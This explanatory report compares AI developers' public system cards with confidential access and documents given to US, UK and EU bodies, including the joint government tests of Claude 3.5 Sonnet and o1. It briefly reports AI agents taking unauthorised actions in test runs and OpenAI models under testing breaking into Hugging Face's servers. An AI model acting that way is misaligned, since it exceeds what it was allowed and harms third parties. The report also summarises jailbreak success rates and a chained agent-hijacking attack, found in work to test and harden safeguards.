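# Public system cards versus confidential disclosures to government AI testers

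## What developers publish, what they hand to governments, and who receives it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, report on their safety testing to the public and to governments. They publish system cards and risk reports. Government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union may also receive things the public does not, such as a model before its release, a version of it that does not refuse dangerous requests, or an unredacted report. The public record is everything about a model's testing that anyone can read. The confidential record is what a developer shows to or files with a government body but does not publish, and the body's own unpublished findings.

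How much the confidential record adds is hard for outsiders to judge because they can't see it. The amount also varies by jurisdiction, because the three jurisdictions built quite different bodies to receive the record.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests of the model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. Some developers, including Google, call it a "model card", an older term that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for a short document on what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Today's cards are much longer, and a good part of them is about danger. The capability sections cover questions such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The safeguard sections report how well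 the measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs, hold up when testers try to get round them. The behaviour sections cover questions such as whether the model deceives its users or acts differently when it seems to recognise a test. Many cards also describe what outside testers did, sometimes including government testers.

Nearly everything in a system card comes from the developer, whose staff choose the tests, run most of them and write up the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the UK government published when it set up its own testing body, said that most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the big AI companies, with no common standard of quality. It also said that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results.

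A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. A system card might contain a score on a test of virology knowledge, but in a risk report the developer has to explain what that score implies, for instance that the danger stays low because filters catch most dangerous requests and staff watch for the rest. This argument depends on details of safeguards and internal security that a company may not want attackers to read, so developers cut passages from these reports before publishing them.

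A pre-deployment test here means a government body's test of a model before its public release. The name is slightly misleading, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it, so the test may come after the model has been doing real work for months. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on such internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

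### The US and UK testers

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to test advanced models, research safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers specified that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for decisions to release models, and does not certify systems as safe. They argued that a state should do this work rather than leave it all to universities or private auditors, because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge and only governments can run them. Some of the secrecy therefore starts with the government's own test material, before a company has handed over anything.

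In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name). The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the work itself would not change.

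The institute still has no right to see a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that its work rests on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. That autumn had shown how fragile the arrangement is. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), relying on press reports, says that the White House asked the leading developers in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that UK AISI regained access only after 17 days. This is at least compatible with the official account in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 12 October, in which ministers confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading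 AI developers and the US Government".

The legal position may change, because in October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Accounts of the amendment's reach differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. In a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, with sanctions for those that refuse. A month later, the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap.

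The American body has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Commerce Department set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 it signed the first agreements of this kind between the US government and industry, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The US and UK jointly tested two models within months.

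The Trump administration kept the institute's testing but changed its purpose. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also made it industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI continued to find faults in developers' products, even though a body with these additional duties is not an obvious critic of the companies it tests. In September 2025, it reported in NIST's *CAISI Works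 with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of evaluations it completed with UK AISI.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and the government renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official description of the updated arrangement. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, whereas the 2025 mandate mentioned only unclassified evaluations. Classified testing can keep results from the public even if the developer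 would prefer to publish them.

Meta appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement, so SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) overstates participation when it concludes from the new signatures that every major American developer was now taking part. The article is more useful on the weakness of the testing body, reporting that it had no permanent legal standing and that its newly appointed director, Collin Burns, was out after four days because the White House worried about his ties to Anthropic.

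By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Burns's successor had resigned, the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director, and the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

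### The EU regulator

UK AISI and the American center are testers. They see a model because its developer lets them, and if they dislike what they find, their main recourse is to tell the developer and others in government. A regulator can demand information. Public debate tends to blur this difference, and the question "do regulators see more than the public?" usually covers both kinds of body. It has to, because testers have had most of the early access, while a regulator, the European AI Office, has the strongest legal claim to developers' documents.

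The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, the Office's founding tasks included developing methods for evaluating general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) and investigating possible infringements of the EU's AI Act, which was not yet law. The Act's duties for providers of such models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

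*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers over providers. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Office's panel of scientific experts raises an alert about a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 lets it order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros.

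*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the European Commission's tool of first choice. The Office had already been receiving information from providers for a year before August, when it gained the power to compel them to send it. Much of this information comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories give the Office a Model Report on the safety and security of each model with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models), while the public gets summaries at most.

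The American and British bodies developed around testing models directly. The European body has so far worked mainly from documents and conversations, though it now has the right to ask for more. An official in London may have spent days attacking a model without having read the safety documentation that an official in Brussels has read.

### Four kinds of confidential material

That contrast is one reason "seeing more" is too coarse a description. At least four things can be confidential, and a government can have any of them without the others.

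*Access to the model* means being able to use it in a form or at a time that the public cannot. The most valuable form is probably a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. But a government that has a model for a week and runs a few weak tests may learn less about it than a careful reader of the system card.

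*The developer's documents* include unredacted versions of public reports, descriptions of how safeguards work, and legally required filings. Officials can learn things from them that testing would not reveal, such as how the company monitors its own staff's use of a model. But the documents are still the developer's account of itself, and even the unredacted versions are not independent evidence.

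*The government's findings* are new information that the government produces with its own tests, often drawing on its own secret information. The developer usually hears at least some of them, since the tests are partly meant to give companies feedback. The government or the developer may tell the public about the findings, or neither may. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published blog posts describing the improvements they had made after the American and British tests. When NIST announced in May 2026 a total of more than 40 evaluations, it did not name the unreleased models among those tested.

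*The standard by which the government judges* is the easiest of the four to overlook. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold, so even someone with a model's complete test results would not know whether it was covered. Britain has no agreed answer to what level of risk is too much, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first on its list of gaps.

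## Three answers to whether governments see more than the public

Nobody seriously disputes that government testers in Washington and London have had access to things the public has not. The disagreement is over whether the additional access is significant and whether it benefits anyone outside government. UK AISI, some of the largest developers and the current US administration hold, for somewhat different reasons, that governments see a great deal more and that this information should be shared confidentially. Sceptics reply that governments learn little more about whether a model is safe, which is what matters. Critics of the secrecy, who include members of Congress from both parties, think outsiders need to be able to check what officials saw and what they did about it, however much they saw.

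Few people hold any of these answers in a pure form. Most took a side while arguing about something narrower, such as one model's release or one executive order. Someone can also hold two at once, for example by thinking that governments see a great deal and that the public should be able to check it.

### Governments see much more, and it belongs in confidence

The best evidence for this answer dates from September 2025, when UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic described their joint work on the same day. UK AISI said in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. OpenAI made a stronger claim in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), saying that the British testers had worked under conditions no real attacker would have, and had found failures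 that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. If that is right, a member of the public could attack the released product for months without learning what the testers learned, because the public has to get past every safeguard at once, while the testers could have some of them switched off.

Anthropic concluded in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that testers find more sophisticated weaknesses when they have deeper access. Internal documents let them target the parts most worth attacking "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". Anthropic also said governments in particular are worth working with because they bring expertise in intelligence analysis and in how serious adversaries behave.

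After one attack by British or American government testers, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single hole. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's team first thought them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described it publicly later. Publishing the method before the fix could have helped attackers. Telling the developer first, then publishing an outline after the fix, is the most persuasive case for a confidential channel. However, these accounts come from the parties to the work, who had an incentive to pick examples that went well.

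The US administration made confidentiality official policy in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to a model, under nondisclosure rules, for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which are organisations selected for early use. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

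The administration then applied the same approach to the rules of the process. The order required a framework for how companies would submit models, and did not make that framework classified. The administration finished it by the August deadline but kept it from the public. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Axios quoted a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This goes well beyond what the developers had argued for in 2025. Their reason for keeping live safeguards and unfixed faults secret does not obviously extend to the rules of a review. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing because no individual American state could fully match its expertise, resources and access. That argument supports showing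 governments more, but leaves open how much they should publish.

### Governments see little that bears on safety

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 with a short model card, which mentioned that UK AISI had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American institute. A critic on an online forum guessed that the British testers had received the shallowest possible access. The critic reasoned that Anthropic would have advertised anything better, and that the card described the techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The critic worried that testers with shallow access might find nothing dangerous in a model, while its users, who have far more time and will have better techniques later, eventually do, which would make a clean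 test result weak evidence of safety.

This was an inference from what a document left out, and it soon became outdated as a description of Anthropic's practice. By September 2025 the company had given both testers versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected. The sceptical answer now needs other grounds, and more recent critics point to how much time testers get, which models they get, and the developer's freedom to refuse.

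Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote that outside evaluators who work with AI companies had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time available, and that the June order's 30 days are a maximum. His comments appear in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a set of expert responses compiled by Rosen and O'Brien. He wanted agencies to be able to use all 30 days, and wanted the framework to set out how companies should act on findings before releasing a model further. OpenAI had conceded part of this in 2025, when it said that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before a release.

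Joe O'Brien, also of IAPS, was more concerned about which models governments test. Companies use some powerful models internally and never release them. A process built around release dates could miss these models, so he asked the NSA to explicitly include them in its benchmarking. Bearman added that a threshold based only on cyber capability could cause the government to miss other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the automation of AI research. These concerns support the sceptic's argument, but neither O'Brien nor Bearman draws the sceptic's conclusion or is hostile to the policy, which IAPS broadly welcomed.

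In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and the institute could not insist. Ticong (2026) reported the refusal in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, drawing on the Financial Times. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by the model's predecessor, Mythos 5. The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's, because the White House reportedly asked in September for new models to be withheld from the UK.

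CAISI, the American tester, has even less standing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The article also notes that system cards from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work. But CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that the companies left out of the cards, and readers of the cards can't tell which explanation is right.

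### Nobody outside can check what governments saw or did

The clearest example of this answer came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the last of the restrictions 18 days later. Five Democratic senators objected in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a limited way around the safeguards. The senators accepted that the concern might have been real, but objected that customers, allies and Congress could neither judge nor plan around a decision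 whose grounds they could not see. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on the standards in use and on whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

Republicans have made a milder version of the same request. In a letter, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. House Democrat Khanna used an August letter, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), to demand the specific justification for blocking CAISI's assessments.

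The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that litigates over the rule of law, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that undisclosed rules block the ordinary ways of holding a government to account, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and a company refused early access cannot find out why. The nonprofit is asking for the framework's text, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

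To show that prompt disclosure is practical, the complaint cites a security incident that July, in which OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. A post-mortem of a break-in differs from the rules of a government review, but the post-mortem seems riskier to publish. The government has not been persuaded so far. In September it released 132 pages, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they told the public very little. At the end of October the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit,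 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Only the criteria for trusted partners would become public. This would catch errors, but the public would still have to trust people whose work it cannot read.

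The critics of secrecy want different things. Budd and Khanna want the findings disclosed, while Liu wants a second expert review. Protect Democracy wants the rules disclosed, as does a coalition of more than 25 organisations which, The Next Web reported, thinks secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants both the rules and the results disclosed. She said in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that without them the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

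### The four points of disagreement

These positions differ on four points: how much more developers disclose to governments than to the public, how much of that extra information governments publish, whether governments can use it, and what drawbacks publishing it would have. The same evidence can matter a lot to one side and not at all to another.

The companies and UK AISI describe how much access developers give government testers. A sceptic would want to know how many days the testers had, which models they never saw, and whether they reached a conclusion. The fairest evidence for both sides would probably come from comparing a government's findings with the developer's own system card for the same model. A serious problem that appears only in the government's findings would show that the access was useful. Critics of secrecy would add that someone independent has to be able to make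 the comparison.

Anyone can count the reports governments publish, but it is less clear which publications should count. Budd would be satisfied if CAISI resumed publishing its assessments. Protect Democracy would still lack what it sued for, and would consider the text of the framework a gain even without test results. Sceptics would read any new report mainly for its stated limits. The administration would not be embarrassed by a low number of reports.

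Developers cite the faults they fixed after government tests as proof that governments can use what they learn. But those fixes show that developers used the findings, which answers only part of the question. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and Transformer reported that the center's evaluations had little influence on what followed. A sceptic would be more convinced if a government test had led a developer to delay or change a release against its own inclination. Critics of secrecy would also want to know the reasons, since they regard the shutdown, a forceful use of a confidential finding, as evidence for their side. Some critics told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that the American center's new informal reporting line to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expected it to bring the center more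 prominence and perhaps more money.

The companies and the testers could support their claim that publication does harm with an example of an attack that succeeded because of a published detail, or of a developer that withdrew access after a government published too much. Their opponents can ask what damage has come from the material already published, including the Hugging Face post-mortems and CAISI's earlier reports. Sceptics about access would also lose if publication led developers to hand over even less, although testers who learned little have little to leak.

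## What the joint US and UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 added to the system cards

Anyone can compare a developer's account with a government's for two models from late 2024. Each developer published its own safety document, and the American and British institutes then published a joint report on the tests they had run before the model's release. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes reported on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed on 18 December. Such evidence has since become scarcer because the American institute's successor stopped publishing its research in 2026.

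Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are long out of date, and so are the scores below. UK AISI wrote in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can finish on their own had been doubling every few months. The reports still matter because they show how much the two governments learned that a reader of the developer's system card could not have known.

The developers barely mentioned the government tests. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a 14-page supplement to an earlier model card, twice names the institutes as testers but gives none of their results. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) is more than 40 pages long and mentions the government tests in one sentence, as "not included in this report", yet it has several pages on the findings of two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference. It had received the institutes' initial findings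 before the release, so it had something to summarise, but the institutes may well have wanted to publish first.

### How the institutes tested

The Sonnet report covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 report, published a month later, covered the same areas except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. For most tests, staff turned the model into an agent. A small program gave the model a task and a list of tools, ran each command the model issued, returned the result, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of turns. Staff tuned the prompts on practice tasks before running the full set.

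The US and UK testers also ran the same tests on several other models, including competitors' models, to see whether the new model offered any capabilities that people couldn't already get. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish comparisons with other companies' models from their own tests for dangerous capabilities.

Many of the scores are Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of N attempts. This measure suits hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. It also makes an unreliable model look better, since a model with a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each try has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). On US AISI's 40 cyber tasks, o1 solved 45 percent within ten attempts, but only 34.5 percent of its individual attempts succeeded.

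In the table, "against" introduces the score of the best other model that the same institute tested. The institutes' cyber scores are all Pass@10.

| Model and domain | Developer's own document | Joint government report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, biology | Improvement described in words, no scores | US: below experts on three question sets, level on one, slightly above on one. UK: unpublished |
| Sonnet, cyber | Improvement described in words, no scores | US: 32.5% against 35%. UK: 90% against 82% on easier tasks, 36% against 29% on harder ones |
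| Sonnet, software | 49.0% on a public test of bug fixing, up from 33.4% for its predecessor | US: 57% against 48%. UK: 66% against 64% |
| Sonnet, safeguards | 89.2% of toxic prompts refused, no scores for deliberate attacks | US: four attacks each got detailed harmful help at least half the time. UK: one attack worked on 77.8% of harmful questions at the first attempt, another on 84.4% of harmful jobs with several steps |
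| o1, biology | Rated medium risk, about ten tests described | US: below experts on four question sets, level on one. UK: unpublished |
| o1, cyber | Rated low risk. 46% of high-school challenges, 13% of college and 13% of professional ones | US: 45% against 35%. UK: 79% against 90% on easier tasks, 46% or 36% against 46% on harder ones |
| o1, software | Rated low risk for autonomy. 40.9% on the same bug-fixing test | US: 48% against 49%. UK: 50% against 67% |
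| o1, safeguards | Scores on four tests with deliberate attacks | Nothing |

### Safeguards

The Sonnet report added most on safeguards. Anthropic had published refusal rates measured on a collection of real chatbot conversations. The new model correctly refused 89.2 percent of the toxic prompts, down from 96.4 percent for its predecessor, and wrongly refused about half as many harmless ones. Anthropic's staff had also tried to provoke harmful answers in 14 policy areas and six languages, and judged the overall rate of harm to be similar to the predecessor's or slightly lower. The published refusal scores don't measure what happens when someone uses a known jailbreak, though someone who read only Anthropic's results would probably conclude that the safeguards mostly held.

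Both institutes measured how well Sonnet's safeguards held up against attacks designed to make it answer harmful requests. US AISI took requests from HarmBench, a public collection, on cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. It had a language model grade each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally thorough help). When staff made the requests directly, 98 percent of Sonnet's answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

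UK AISI reused, unchanged, an attack it had developed against the previous Sonnet. The new model complied with 77.8 percent of HarmBench requests on a single attempt, and with 97.8 percent in at least one of five attempts. The attack barely affected the model's competence, lowering its score on a graduate-level science test from 60.6 to 60.1 percent. UK AISI also gave Sonnet simulated tools and multi-step malicious tasks, such as fraud, and a simple attack raised its compliance from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. The institute concluded that the model's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

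The institutes wrote that the results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. They tested only the model's built-in defences, not other measures a company might take against misuse, so the figures don't measure the overall risk. The American grading is also a weak point, because staff calibrated the grader on 50 answers they had marked without written criteria. UK AISI checked its grader more thoroughly. For each combination of model, dataset and attack, its staff reread at least 80 of the answers the grader had counted as compliant and agreed with it more than 90% of the time. The difference between Sonnet's behaviour with and without an attack is far too large for grading errors to explain.

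The report identifies every attack only by a label, such as "Known Attack #1". Its two halves use unrelated naming systems, and one attack that UK AISI had modified appears only in the US half. The institutes probably withheld the details because the attacks worked on a product that was on sale, but this means outsiders can't repeat the tests or check whether Anthropic later fixed these vulnerabilities.

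According to an appendix, US AISI used a helpful-only version of the new Sonnet, which was not available to the public, as its grader. Staff chose it because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful material. Anthropic's addendum does not mention this. In June 2024, the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had raised the suspicion that UK AISI's access to the previous model was shallow. By the autumn, at least one institute had deeper access. However, the institutes mention the helpful-only model solely as a grader, so this is not evidence that anyone used it to measure dangerous capabilities.

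All the public evidence on o1's safeguards came from OpenAI. The institutes did not explain why they left safeguards out, but the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release, so the results might have meant little. OpenAI reported that o1 gave safe answers to 94 percent of jailbreaks written by human testers and to 99 percent of those found in ChatGPT traffic. On StrongREJECT, an academic test that scores a model against the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each prompt, o1 scored 0.72, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 0.84 for o1-preview, the early version of o1 released in September. OpenAI also let people attack o1 in an online arena run by the company Gray Swan, where 5 or 6 percent of attempts succeeded. These tests are much more informative than a refusal rate, but neither institute published a check on them.

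### Biology

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the results with LAB-Bench's existing scores from PhD-level biologists. Sonnet did worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences when given software tools for that work. o1 did worse than the experts on everything except tables, although it matched them on cloning when US AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 tries.

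These questions are only indirectly related to weapons. US AISI noted in the Sonnet report that it had tested research tasks rather than knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it said it was still uncertain how the scores translated into real-world risk.

Anthropic had run its own tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, and had assessed whether Sonnet could improve the work of non-experts. It reported, without giving scores, that the model had improved on both knowledge and skills but did not need "ASL-3" safeguards, the next, stricter level in its safety policy. The government report therefore has the only scores on biological research in either document, and they cover the less worrying part of the subject.

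OpenAI was far more open about biology than the governments were, and nothing in the published government report addresses the danger as directly as OpenAI's results do. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It had 46 experts compare several models' answers to questions about creating biological threats with answers from human experts. A version of o1 without safety training won 75 percent of its comparisons on accuracy.

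OpenAI's and US AISI's tests overlapped on one set of 108 questions about faulty lab protocols, which OpenAI rewrote as open questions and US AISI left as multiple choice. Both found that o1 scored below the human experts. The result is small, but it independently confirms something OpenAI had reported about its own model.

UK AISI assessed both models' biological capabilities and published neither set of findings. Both joint reports use the same sentence, which says only that the institute is not publishing its findings in this domain "at this time". The news service MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted the omission on the day the first report came out. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the findings were alarming. The test questions may have been too sensitive to describe, or the institute may withhold its biology results whatever they are.

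The published results were enough to alarm some readers. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a response to the Sonnet report from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes significant shortcomings in both biology and safeguards. The safeguard results support this well, but the biology results support it less because Sonnet beat the experts only on multiple-choice sequence questions, and only with tools.

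### Cyber

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. US AISI's 40 challenges came from Cybench, a public collection drawn from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 47, of which 15 were public and 32 private, and graded them by the skill they required. One group suited a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with no security background, and a harder one suited an "apprentice" with one to three years in the profession.

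Private tasks are valuable because a model may have seen the solutions to public ones during training. UK AISI found that Sonnet did slightly worse on the institute's private tasks than on public ones. That may be because Sonnet had seen some of the public solutions, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

In the most informative British work on Sonnet, staff manually helped the model with three tasks it had failed, giving it hints or correcting it as it went along. It still finished none of them. In one case, it could not write a working attack even after staff gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code. These failures show more clearly than a percentage how far the model was from a skilled hacker's work. Anthropic had written only that Sonnet was better at certain types of challenge.

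OpenAI and US AISI reported different results for o1. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges and found that it performed about as well as o1-preview or worse. US AISI found that o1 outperformed every model it was compared with, including o1-preview, solving 45 percent of tasks against 35 percent. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

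The ten-point lead is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks. The score of 45 percent for o1 equals 18 tasks, and the best other model's 35 percent equals 14. The institutes reported a standard error for each score, which indicates how much the score would typically change with a different draw of similar tasks. For a share p of N tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)). For o1 that is √(0.45 × 0.55/39) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and for the best other model it is 7.6. If the two models had faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11 points, which is larger than the gap.

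Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat stronger. o1 solved all 14 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, and four more. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour o1 about one time in 16, the same chance as a fair coin landing heads four times in a row. So o1 was probably better at these challenges, but the evidence is weak, and o1 solved one of the three cryptography challenges in only one attempt out of ten.

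UK AISI found no lead for o1. On the easier tasks, o1 solved 79 percent and the upgraded Sonnet solved 90 percent. The summary in the o1 report gives 46 percent for both models on the apprentice tasks, but the detailed results give 36 percent for o1, as does the web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. With 13 tasks, the stated number, six solved would make 46 percent and five would make 38, but no whole number makes 36, so the lower figure may be the mistake. The two figures differ by about one task.

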